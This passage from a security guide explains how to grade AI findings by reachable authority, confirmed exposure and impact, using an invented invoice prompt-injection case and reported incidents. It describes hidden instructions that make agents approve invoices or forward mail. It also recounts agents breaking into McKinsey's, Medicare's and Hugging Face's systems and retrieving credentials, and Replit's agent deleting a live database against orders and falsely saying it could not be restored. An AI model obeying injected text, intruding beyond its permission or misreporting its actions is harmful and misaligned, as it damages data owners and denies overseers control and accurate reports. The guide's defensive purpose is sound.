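2. Everything the model can read, including data that the application adds to the prompt without being asked.
3. Every tool the model can call, with the account that the tool uses and the permissions of that account.
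4. Every program or person that acts on the output, such as a browser, another agent or a payment system.
5. Every check along the way, and whether ordinary code enforces it or the developer has merely asked the model to observe it.

The third list often contains surprises. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that is supposed to read the current user's files but logs in with a privileged account that can open everyone's files.

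The tester then traces paths from the first list to the things an attacker might want, and labels each step. A step is "demonstrated" if somebody has made it happen in a test, "configured but untested" if the settings or code show it should work, and "assumed" if there is no evidence. The finding is proved only up to the first step nobody has demonstrated.

### One injection in three deployments

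In another invented case, a supplier's invoice contains a hidden paragraph that gives any model reading it three orders: tell the reader that the supplier's bank details have changed, email recent messages about payments to an outside address, and approve the invoice. A tester gives this file to the same model in three products, 100 times in each. In each product, the model tries to carry out the orders in 40 of the 100 runs.

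| Deployment | What happens in 40 of 100 attempts | Ceiling on severity |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering bot with no tools | An employee sees false bank details | Whatever the employee does after reading them |
| Assistant that reads a mailbox and sends mail | Messages about payments also go to the attacker | The whole mailbox, and accounts that its messages can unlock |
| Agent that approves invoices | The agent approves the attacker's invoice | £50,000 a day until somebody notices |

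The most a hijacked bot can do depends on how the product displays its answers. If the page loads images from outside addresses, the conversation could leak, so the tester should check this before reporting that a bot without tools can't send anything out.

The mailbox assistant has permission to read and send mail for one person. Its authority also extends to accounts that its permissions don't list. For any account whose password-reset links or login codes go to that mailbox, an attacker can request a link or code and have the assistant forward it.

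The payment agent has no access to the bank. On this path, its only permission is to change an invoice's status to "approved". Every evening, the company's payment software pays approved invoices of up to £10,000 each, and the bank limits payments to £50,000 a day. The tester has traced the path as follows.

| Step | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's invoice enters the prompt | The tester emailed it from an outside account | Demonstrated |
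| The model follows the hidden orders | 40 of 100 attempts | Demonstrated |
| The agent approves the invoice | The status changed in a copy of the system | Demonstrated |
| The payment software pays it | The settings allow automatic payment up to £10,000 | Configured but untested |
| The money reaches the attacker | The software pays only listed suppliers, and nobody has checked how a supplier gets onto the list | Assumed |

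This is a confirmed vulnerability, because an outsider can get his own invoice approved. Nobody has shown that he can get paid. If the company consents, the tester could check the fourth step by submitting a one-penny invoice from a test supplier. If the finance department carefully vets every new supplier, a stranger probably can't complete the attack, though a dishonest existing supplier still could.

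If the model obeys the attacker's orders 40 per cent of the time, an attacker who submits ten invoices of £9,000 can expect four approvals, worth £36,000. A more robust model that obeyed 4 per cent of the time would cut the expected total to £3,600, but he could get back to £36,000 by submitting 100 invoices. Lowering the bank's daily limit to, say, £2,000 would reduce the most he could take in a day, even if the model still obeyed 40 per cent of the time.

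The same reasoning applies to threats other than injection. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences, and relates the threats to deployment types and design choices such as access to resources.

### Three practical rules

Tracing every path takes time, but three published rules offer quicker checks. OWASP's entry on excessive agency describes three root causes of damaging actions. Excessive functionality means a tool can do things the job does not require. Excessive permissions mean the account the tool uses has too much access. Excessive autonomy means the system takes high-impact actions without an independent check.

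OWASP illustrates excess functionality, permissions and autonomy with an assistant that summarises incoming mail. Its plugin can also send mail, so a malicious message can make the assistant forward sensitive information to an attacker. A plugin that can only read mail would remove the excess functionality, a read-only login would remove the excess permissions, and requiring the user to review every draft and press "send" would remove the excess autonomy. OWASP adds that logging and rate limits can reduce the damage but will not prevent the problem. It also advises developers to have the downstream system, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed.

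According to Infosecurity Magazine, excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list. In the new edition, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model's outputs can reach.

OWASP's test works well for the mail summariser, which has powers it doesn't need. It is less useful for the payment agent, because "excessive" means more than the job requires, and this agent's job is to approve payments. An auditor could find no surplus function or permission, and the agent could still approve an attacker's invoice. The auditor would find that danger only by asking about the agent's autonomy.

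Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule about data theft. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The mailbox assistant has all three. The question-answering bot can't communicate externally if its page loads nothing from outside. The payment agent may lack that ability too, because approving an invoice doesn't send data to anyone. The rule could therefore miss a system that loses £50,000 a day.

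Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" includes approving an invoice, so the payment agent has all three properties. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Many useful agents need all three. Meta's example, an imaginary "Email-Bot", might need to read mail from various senders, search the existing inbox and send replies.

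An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule in which the overlap of any two properties is labeled "Safe". But an agent that reads web pages and updates a company's public website could publish an attacker's message without access to any private data. This agent has only two of the properties unless the website counts as a "sensitive system", and the rule doesn't settle whether it does. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, also criticizes the rule's logic, using the Email-Bot as its example, and notes Meta's own warning that the rule is not a "finish line for mitigating risk".

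Because the rule applies to each session separately, it can also miss attacks that span sessions. An injection could make an agent save a note in its memory, and the agent might treat that note as trustworthy in a later session with access to private data. Neither session would break the rule if the developer forgot to count saved notes as untrusted input.

These rules all give yes-or-no results, so they can't distinguish an agent that can spend £50 from one that can spend £50,000. They are most useful for deciding which systems to trace first.

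### Scoring a whole path

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) assigns numbers to entire attack paths. It models a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, draws on health records and calls outside tools. An attacker has three possible goals: to interfere with medical procedures, to leak health records or to block access to them. For each goal, the paper draws a tree of the ways to reach it. Each path consists of preconditions, things that must already have gone wrong, followed by the attack itself.

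Each step gets an exploitability score from version 3.1 of CVSS:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors represent how remotely the attacker can work, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. A higher score means an easier attack, and the maximum is about 3.89. The scores combine as follows:

- If any one of several steps is enough, the group gets the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
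- If the attacker needs all of the steps, the group gets the lowest score, because the hardest one limits him.
- If preconditions come before an attack, the path gets the lower of the two scores. The attack also takes on the complexity of most of its preconditions, and a tie counts as high complexity.

Impact enters the calculation only once, at the goal. Many paths share steps such as a stolen login, so scoring impact at every step would count the same harm repeatedly.

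Prompt injection that interferes with medical procedures has five alternative preconditions, including a stolen password and a hijacked computer. Their scores range from 2.07 to 3.89, and the group's score is the highest of these, 3.89. The injection and the path also score 3.89. A high impact on integrity adds 3.60, for a total of 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculate the score with various defences in place.

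| Defences | Preconditions | Injection | Path | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| One precondition made harder | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| All preconditions made harder | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Only the injection made harder | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| All preconditions made harder, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

In the last row, human approval does not change the final score, although it belongs to the most expensive class of defence, because the preconditions already limit the path to 1.62. The method is useful for this kind of comparison because it shows a team where further spending would not lower the score.

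The absolute scores are much less informative, because 13 of the 15 branches in the results score exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to modelling choices, such as assuming that the attacker works over a network and that no defences are in place, and say that the relative changes matter more. But in the invoice example too, equally easy attacks on the two systems would both score 7.5 if the theft of a mailbox counted as a high loss of confidentiality and a fraudulent payment as a high loss of integrity.

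Taking the lowest score also ignores the number of steps. If an attack needs two independent steps that each work 40 per cent of the time, it succeeds 16 per cent of the time, but taking the minimum would give 40 per cent. CVSS scores are not probabilities, so this is not an arithmetic error, but a fragile chain of five steps can get the same score as a single step.

The model also leaves out effects that spread into external systems, which is how the payment agent does its damage. It treats control of the prompt channel, for example through a stolen login, as a precondition for indirect injection. An attacker who can poison a knowledge base may not need a login, so the drop to 5.3 after hardening the preconditions is probably too optimistic.

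Nagaraja and Bahsi took these scores from published flaws that resemble each step, not from attacks on a real assistant. They intended the method for early design. Every step counts as assumed under the marks used for the invoice path.

### When the ceiling misleads

A report can easily make the ceiling, meaning the most a hijacked system could reach, sound like something the test achieved. With enough assumed steps, a tester can connect almost any mailbox to the chief executive's bank account. A tester can limit this by basing the ceiling only on demonstrated and configured steps, and listing the assumed ones separately as questions to investigate. A high ceiling is a good reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't raise the evidence grade.

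A trace of reachable authority also goes out of date. Hardy's compiler became dangerous when somebody added a licence, although the code that did the damage hadn't changed. An agent's authority can likewise grow even if nobody touches the agent, for example when finance raises the limit for automatic payments. A trace therefore needs a date and a list of the connected systems, and somebody has to repeat it when those systems change. The 40 per cent rate might still be accurate after such a change, so people may be tempted to reuse the whole report, including the outdated trace.

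Human approval is the usual safeguard for a system with extensive reachable authority, and both OWASP and Meta recommend it. It works only if the approver sees the real action. Suppose the payment agent writes a summary for a manager: "Routine invoice from a regular supplier. Approve?" The injection that hijacked the agent can also dictate this summary, so the manager may be approving a description written by the attacker. Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the actual request, showing the amount, the recipient and the account number.

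Even when the approval screen shows accurate details, the manager's check mostly reduces how often the attack succeeds. If he catches nine out of ten fraudulent invoices, the attack succeeds 4 per cent of the time instead of 40, but a fraudulent invoice that gets past him can be as large as before. He may also catch a smaller share if he has to approve 200 invoices a day. The approval step is configured but untested until a tester, with the company's agreement, mixes fake invoices in with the real ones and measures how many he catches.

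A hijacked system can cause some harm without tools if people act on its output. The question-answering bot has the smallest reachable authority of the three, but an employee who believes its false bank details could send an attacker more than £50,000. In the healthcare model, interfering with medical procedures includes giving clinicians unsafe guidance, and the attack path is complete when a clinician follows it. The trace should therefore include people who act on the output, although what they will do is usually an assumption.

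Reachable authority is least useful for grading a jailbreak whose output the user can misuse elsewhere. The chatbot may have almost none, so an assessor learns more from what the attacker gains.

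## Confirmed exposure: proving that real data reached the wrong party

A trace of reachable authority tells a team which data a hijacked system could hand over. A finding becomes a confirmed exposure when somebody proves that real protected data did reach a party with no right to it. The proof has to answer four questions:

1. Is the data real?
2. Whose is it?
3. Did it reach someone who was not entitled to it?
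4. How much of it did?

The grade depends on the first three questions. The amount of data may stay unknown for weeks, although it matters a lot for severity and for deciding whom to tell. In the retailer's case, a log entry for the tester's request can be enough to answer all four questions for one record, but it doesn't show what other visitors received.

An exposure doesn't require an attacker or have to be repeatable. A brief server fault counts if the logs prove that it showed one customer another customer's order. A test between a tester's own two accounts doesn't expose anyone's data, even if it works every time, because the tester was entitled to see both sets of records.

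### Accessible, accessed and taken

Data is accessible if an outsider could read it, accessed if an outsider did read it, and taken if a copy has left the owner's control. Accessible data is evidence of a vulnerability. Access by someone with no right to the data is an exposure, and taking the data makes it worse because repairing the flaw doesn't recover the copy. With a chatbot, access and taking are nearly the same event, since text on the user's screen has already reached the user's device. An intruder working inside the owner's systems, however, can read data without taking a copy out.

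These differences were central to a dispute over Lilli, the AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. In February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall ran an autonomous attack agent against it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found 22 addresses on Lilli's servers that accepted requests without a login. One of them stored users' searches in a database. Its code handled the submitted values safely but copied the field names straight into the database command, which allowed SQL injection. After 15 rounds of attempts guided by error messages, the agent began receiving live data.

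CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as accessible, and said it limited its testing to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and their scope. These statements can both be true, because a single command can count the rows in a database table, so an attacker can learn that 46.5 million messages exist without reading any. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), an outside commentary, objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or attack code, and that readers can't tell whether its figures are records retrieved or rows counted.

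McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. The firm added in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that its investigation, with help from outside forensic specialists, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

McKinsey's statement leaves out staff, so it doesn't contradict CodeWall's claim that its agent saw a real employee identifier and read individual employees' search histories. If that claim is true, some employee data did reach an outsider. It is also disputed whether CodeWall was entitled to see this data. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he considered McKinsey's disclosure policy explicit authorisation, but according to the commentary, nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems. Price also said that McKinsey's team had read and amended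 the blog post before publication, which makes it unlikely that CodeWall made up the access.

The Lilli case is a confirmed vulnerability with a probable exposure of an unknown, perhaps small, amount of employee data. The figure of 46.5 million counts the messages that were accessible, but some later accounts treated them as messages the agent had accessed. SmarterX wrote that the agent had "extracted" them, though it also passed on a report that only file names had been accessed. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, overstated the exposure by saying the agent had gained access to the messages. It also played down the possible exposure of client data by stating that none was compromised, when McKinsey had said only that there was "no evidence" of it.

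The strength of McKinsey's "no evidence" statement depends on what the investigators could have seen. They knew when CodeWall's agent had been active and could search the records for those hours. But Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and ruling out earlier intruders would have required detailed logs for the whole period. McKinsey hasn't published how far back its logs go, so its statement is better evidence about CodeWall than about anyone who may have found the same flaw earlier.

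### An invented patient or a real one?

Nobody seriously doubted that the rows in Lilli's database were real, but when the evidence is text from a language model, the hardest question is often whether the data is real. A model that has learned the layout of medical reports can fill every field with a plausible value and make the age match the date of birth and the drug match the diagnosis, so a detailed, consistent report doesn't prove that the patient exists. A real leak can also look invented, because the model may paraphrase the record or mix it with other text.

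*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a case that the public evidence still doesn't settle. Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, says that during ordinary use, ChatGPT gave him detailed medical information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. He reported the incident to OpenAI through Bugcrowd.

A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible", said that it contained too little information, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed another, insisting that the data was real, but it was marked as a duplicate. He then filed a third under a title beginning "URGENT: CRITICAL DATA BREACH". The earlier report was eventually reopened, with a message saying that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which occurred only under narrow conditions. The report received the top priority, P1, and a $2,000 reward,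 and was marked "Resolved".

OpenAI acknowledged only that Uzonyi had seen unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to his conversation, and said it had addressed the underlying issue.

Uzonyi's account is inconsistent about what OpenAI confirmed. In his abstract, he writes that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic and belonged to another user. Beneath his chronology, he writes that OpenAI did not confirm that the content belonged to another user, or even that it contained personal or health information. He also states that the validation depended on a check against internal logs, but later calls this an unconfirmed inference. In both cases, the more cautious version is more reliable because it fits the messages he reproduces.

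Uzonyi offers two possible causes. Servers that run language models cache some of their computation to avoid processing the same text twice, and a mix-up in this cache could have put another user's text into his conversation. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have searched stored files without restricting the search to his own, which would explain why the content looked like part of an uploaded document. He ran no controlled tests to tell these apart and presents neither as established. His title mentions "prompt injection", but he doesn't believe any injection was involved.

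Other explanations fit OpenAI's wording. The model could have reproduced a document from its training data, which would mean Uzonyi saw a real person's details, but not from another user's account. Or a fault could have made the model generate text unrelated to the conversation, about a patient who doesn't exist. The second explanation is less consistent with a P1 rating, because a company would seldom treat a made-up patient as critical.

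The public evidence supports grading the case as a confirmed vulnerability with a probable exposure. Even the vulnerability grade depends on OpenAI's word, because the company has not said which boundary failed and no outsider has repeated the result. The P1 rating and the payment show how seriously OpenAI took the report, but they don't establish that the patient exists. OpenAI may have logs that would confirm the exposure or rule it out.

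Uzonyi argues that, either way, a report of somebody else's data should go to a reviewer with access to the logs before anyone closes it as not reproducible. He also wants reviewers to treat specific, consistent personal details as a reason to check. Such details are weak evidence of a leak, but missing a real leak is much worse than searching the logs unnecessarily.

### Five kinds of proof

No single method answers all four questions in every case.

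| Method | Is it real? | Whose is it? | Did it reach the wrong party? | How much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary data | Yes, for the planted record | Shows which store it came from | Yes, if it turns up with an outsider | No |
| Comparison with the original records | Yes, if enough fields match | Yes | No | Only for output that somebody kept |
| Server and retrieval logs | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
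| Outbound network records | No | No | Something reached a given address | A rough upper limit |
| Two-account test | Yes | The tester's | Only shows that it could | No |

Canary data consists of unique planted records, like the beekeeper note in the test of the retailer's chatbot. A random code of 12 letters and digits has about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible values, so a chatbot that repeats one did not guess it. Putting a different code in each database, mailbox and file shows which of them leaked. The method fails if the code reached the chatbot by another route, for example because the tester once pasted it into a chat and the product's memory feature kept it. If a stranger obtains a canary from a live customer table, at least part of that table has leaked.

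An operator can compare a suspicious record with the original in its database, but a match on one field is weak evidence that the record is real. Suppose a retailer has one million customers, each with a different phone number, and the model is equally likely to invent any of one billion numbers. One invented number in 1,000 will belong to a customer, so a tester who collects 5,000 invented records should expect about five matches. A name, an address and an order that all match the same customer are far harder to explain by chance. Even a full match doesn't show how the text reached the model, which might have learned it from a public web page. A mismatch doesn't prove that the record was invented, because the customer may have moved.

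Logs are usually the best evidence. Ideally they show which user made the request, which records the application fetched, what text went into the prompt and what answer the user received. Many systems keep only part of this, such as the number of documents a search returned, or delete it after a few weeks. Logs can also miss the step where the fault occurred. If Uzonyi's cache theory were right, the retrieval log for his conversation might look normal, since the other person's text would have entered after retrieval. An investigator would have to examine the final prompt or the cache's records.

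Network logs show when data left, where it went and roughly how much. If two megabytes left a server during an attack and a typical record takes up two kilobytes, the attacker got about 1,000 records, or several times that if the data was compressed. In a case like Lilli, 46.5 million messages at an assumed 500 bytes each would come to about 23 gigabytes, which would be hard to miss in the logs. However, encryption normally hides the content, and the traffic may go through a trusted service, as it did when Bing's servers delivered the stolen title in SearchLeak. If the data leaves from an employee's browser at home, the company's network logs may have no trace of it.

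A two-account test can mislead if both accounts belong to the same organisation, because the product may deliberately share more data between them. A successful test also does not show whether the flaw exposed anyone's data before the test.

### Checking without spreading the data

A careless check can cause a second exposure. A tester who sees what may be a stranger's medical record should not ask for another, call any phone number in it, or paste it into a search engine or another chatbot. Her report should give the exact time, her user account and the conversation identifier so the operator can find the original output. If she includes a screenshot, she should black out the personal details, since dozens of people may be able to open a bug tracker entry. Uzonyi's write-up similarly describes the data only by category.

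Sending a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, instead of the data itself does little to protect a phone number. Somebody with an ordinary computer can hash a billion possible numbers and look for the one that matches. Sending the conversation identifier is better because only people who can already open the operator's logs can use it to find the data.

At the operator, one or two people with authorised access can do the comparison and share only the result, for instance that the name, address and order all match one customer who is not the reporter. They should preserve the original output under restricted access, because deleting it could destroy the only proof of what the reporter saw.

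### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model opened non-public files on a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI was using the model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament, the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

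OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, while reviewing past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

OpenAI's description of what the model had obtained changed over those weeks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI's comment at the time of the announcement, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives the fuller list that followed.

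| OpenAI's account | What the model obtained or did | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Email of 10 September | Read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file | No evidence of access |
| Comment after the announcement | Accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names | Not mentioned |
| Statement of 28 September | Retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, ran commands, wrote files | Retrieved |

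The change on credentials matters most because a password or access key may open other systems. The "no evidence" in the first email was probably an honest report of an unfinished review, but a reader at Services Australia could easily have taken it as a finding that the credentials were safe.

This is a confirmed exposure because real files belonging to Services Australia reached a company with no right to them. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Unusually, most of the proof came from the intruder, which had records of what its own agent had done. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The admission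 is good evidence that the access happened, because it embarrassed the company. It is less reliable evidence of how far the access went, because OpenAI had an interest in presenting it as limited.

The claim that no patient's records leaked has better support than OpenAI's word. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. If so, the model couldn't have read patients' records in the portal, although it is worth checking whether the retrieved credentials worked anywhere else.

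OpenAI's models also used three other agencies' sites, where it is harder to tell whether they were entitled to the data. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals and the settings of a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear to what extent this information was meant to be public, since that depended on the agency's access policies. A crime statistics tool in New South Wales supplied credentials to every visitor's browser, and its server returned internal logs and settings when a model used those credentials. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass access controls failed, and the statistics the agents downloaded appear to have been public. Only the institute's case is clearly not an exposure, and the other two can't be settled until the agencies say what they meant the public to see.

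### When the law requires notice

Confirming an exposure of personal data can start a legal deadline. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. Unauthorised access is enough, so nobody has to prove that the data was taken or misused. A flaw through which no data passed is not a breach under this definition. The definition also covers incidents other than exposure, such as an agent deleting customer records without showing them to anyone.

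The organisation responsible for the data must notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Notification is not required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but the organisation must still document what happened. If the risk to people is likely to be high, it generally must tell them too. European regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

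If the retailer receives the screenshot at nine on Monday morning and an engineer finds the matching log entry at three that afternoon, the 72 hours run until three on Thursday. Leaving the screenshot unread for a month wouldn't extend the deadline, because regulators expect a prompt investigation. The GDPR lets the retailer supply information in phases, so it doesn't need all the answers by Thursday. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

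The US rule on health data puts the burden of proof on the organisation. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), an impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information is presumed to be a breach, with a few exceptions. To rebut the presumption, the organisation must demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised, using an assessment of at least four factors:

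- what kind of information it was, and how easily someone could identify the patient
- who used it or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk, for example by getting reliable assurances that the recipient destroyed it

Under HIPAA, a hospital that cannot show a low probability that patient data was compromised must notify the patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Suppose an attacker hijacks a hospital's assistant and makes it open a patient's file, and the logs that would show whether the contents left the system are missing. This finding is graded as a confirmed vulnerability, because nobody has proved that the data reached the attacker. The hospital may still have to notify the patient, because it will struggle to show a low probability of compromise without the logs.

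The presumption applies only once protected health information is involved, so the hospital still has to find out whether the patient record is real or invented. HIPAA covers most healthcare providers, health insurers, clearing houses that process their data, and companies that handle health information for them. It generally doesn't cover test results that a patient uploads to a consumer chatbot herself. Uzonyi's use of the term "protected health information" therefore doesn't establish that HIPAA applied to his case, though other privacy laws might.

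Notification can be appropriate before anyone finds misuse. In March 2025, contact details and health information of up to 3,000 applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales were uploaded to an AI platform, reportedly ChatGPT. The state's Reconstruction Authority announced this in October and notified the privacy commissioner. According to a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the authority had no evidence that any of the information had become public but could not rule it out. Even so, the upload had already given the data to a company that wasn't meant to have it.

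Unless the retrieved credentials identified individual people, the Medicare case would probably not have been a personal data breach under the GDPR, because the portal held only aggregate statistics. But it revealed a gap that could matter when personal data is exposed. The GDPR requires the organisation responsible for the data to report a breach, and the deadline starts only when that organisation becomes aware of it. Here the intruder had the evidence four weeks before the victim did. OpenAI attributed the delay to validating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the October hearing, Kwon said the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents.

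## Confirmed impact: showing what the organisation or its users lost

OpenAI's model took files from Australia's Medicare portal, which proves an exposure but doesn't show what anyone lost. Confirmed impact requires proof that an organisation or a person suffered a consequence, and that the finding led to it. The consequence could be stolen money, an outage, a duty to notify customers or harm to someone's health, whether or not any data leaked.

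Projected impact is an estimate of what the organisation or its users would lose if somebody exploited a flaw, and it counts towards the flaw's severity. Such an estimate can end up being misreported as an actual loss. In the invoice test, the tester showed only that the payment agent would approve an outsider's invoice. Suppose she applies the bank's daily limit and writes that an attacker "could obtain up to £50,000 a day". A manager shortens this to "daily exposure of £50,000". The finance director multiplies by 365 and tells the board that the flaw "costs us £18.25 million a year".

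The first summary left out the word "could" and the two steps that nobody had demonstrated. The annual figure also depends on nobody noticing the missing money for a year. So far the company has lost only the hours its staff spent on the test.

### A coding agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to change nothing more without his permission. Lemkin published screenshots of the agent's replies, in which it reported deleting the database without permission and losing records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

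Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, so the owner and the vendor agree on the main consequence. The record counts are weaker evidence because they came from the agent's output, which also included the false statement that Lemkin could not restore the data. Replit's rollback function restored it.

The confirmed impact is the temporary loss of a working database and the time Lemkin spent recovering it. The incident involved no attacker, jailbreak or exposure. Lemkin had told the model not to make changes, but no ordinary code enforced that instruction. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

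### Tracing a loss to its cause

Lemkin could watch the agent act, but the link between a model's behaviour and a loss is often less direct. Suppose the retailer's logs prove that its chatbot gave strangers the records of 1,000 customers in March, and 12 of those customers report fraudulent orders in April. The retailer needs to establish several things before it can say the leak caused the frauds.

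Attributing fraud to a leak requires a timeline, since an order placed in February can't be the result of a leak in March. It also requires evidence that the leak led to each fraud. If a fraudster repeats the note about the beekeeper, which appeared only in the leaked record, that is good evidence that he got the details from the leak. Using only a name and an address is weaker evidence, because he could have found those in many places.

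The retailer must then estimate how many of the 12 customers would have suffered fraud without the leak. If 4 in every 1,000 of its other customers reported fraud in April, about 4 of the 12 would probably have suffered it anyway, and the leak accounts for about 8. If 4 frauds a month are normal, chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one month in 1,000. The comparison can't show which customers the leak harmed. It could also mislead if the 1,000 differ from the rest, for example because people who use the chatbot order more often.

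It is harder to decide whether the cost of responding to a report counts as impact. If the retailer pays an investigator £20,000 and she finds that the chatbot invented the record, the retailer has lost money, but not because of a leak. Counting such costs would raise every investigated report to the highest grade. It seems better to count only the cost of undoing damage, such as rebuilding a server that an intruder controlled, and to record the cost of checking the claim separately. The cost of precautions falls between the two, since a company may replace 500 passwords after confirming that an intruder took 5 of them.

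The system's owner is usually the one who can confirm an impact. A tester can prove that an agent approves false invoices, but only the company and its bank can see whether money left the account. But owners may have reasons to understate a loss in public or overstate it to an insurer, so a bank statement or an outage log is better evidence than a press release.

### Incidents, hazards and material events

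The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) makes a similar distinction between what happened and what might have happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to health, including mental health
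- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where harm to property includes an organisation's financial and reputational losses

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. A vulnerability that a tester has demonstrated using only her own two accounts is therefore a hazard. An exposure of personal data can be an incident even if nobody misuses the data, because it may violate privacy law. The OECD's line between hazard and incident therefore differs from the line between exposure and impact.

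The OECD also runs a monitor that applies these labels to news reports. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classes the break-in described below as an incident, on the grounds that a security breach is itself "a direct harm to property and organizational assets". The explanation is AI-generated, not an official view. The label is defensible, but by that reasoning any successful intrusion would count as harm, even if the owner lost nothing.

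US securities law sets a stricter test. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Materiality doesn't depend on how clever the attack was. A new kind of prompt injection that causes a large company no loss is probably immaterial, while a stolen password that stops its deliveries for a week may well be material.

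The rule covers effects that are "reasonably likely" as well as those that have occurred, so a company may have to disclose an incident before it has lost any money. Readers therefore have to check whether a filing describes an important consequence that the company had already suffered or one that it expected. Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A fraudulent payment of £50,000 could ruin a small supplier but be immaterial to a multinational, though the sum alone doesn't determine whether a loss is material.

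### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still assessing whether customer data was affected, and had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

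At that point Hugging Face had confirmed the damage but didn't know who was responsible. It also didn't know which model had powered the agents, and suggested it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one that anyone can download. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.

Matching evidence from the two companies linked the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July about activity inside its research network led investigators to files that its agents had stored on an outside service, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Any one of these matches might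 have had another explanation, but together they are strong evidence. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

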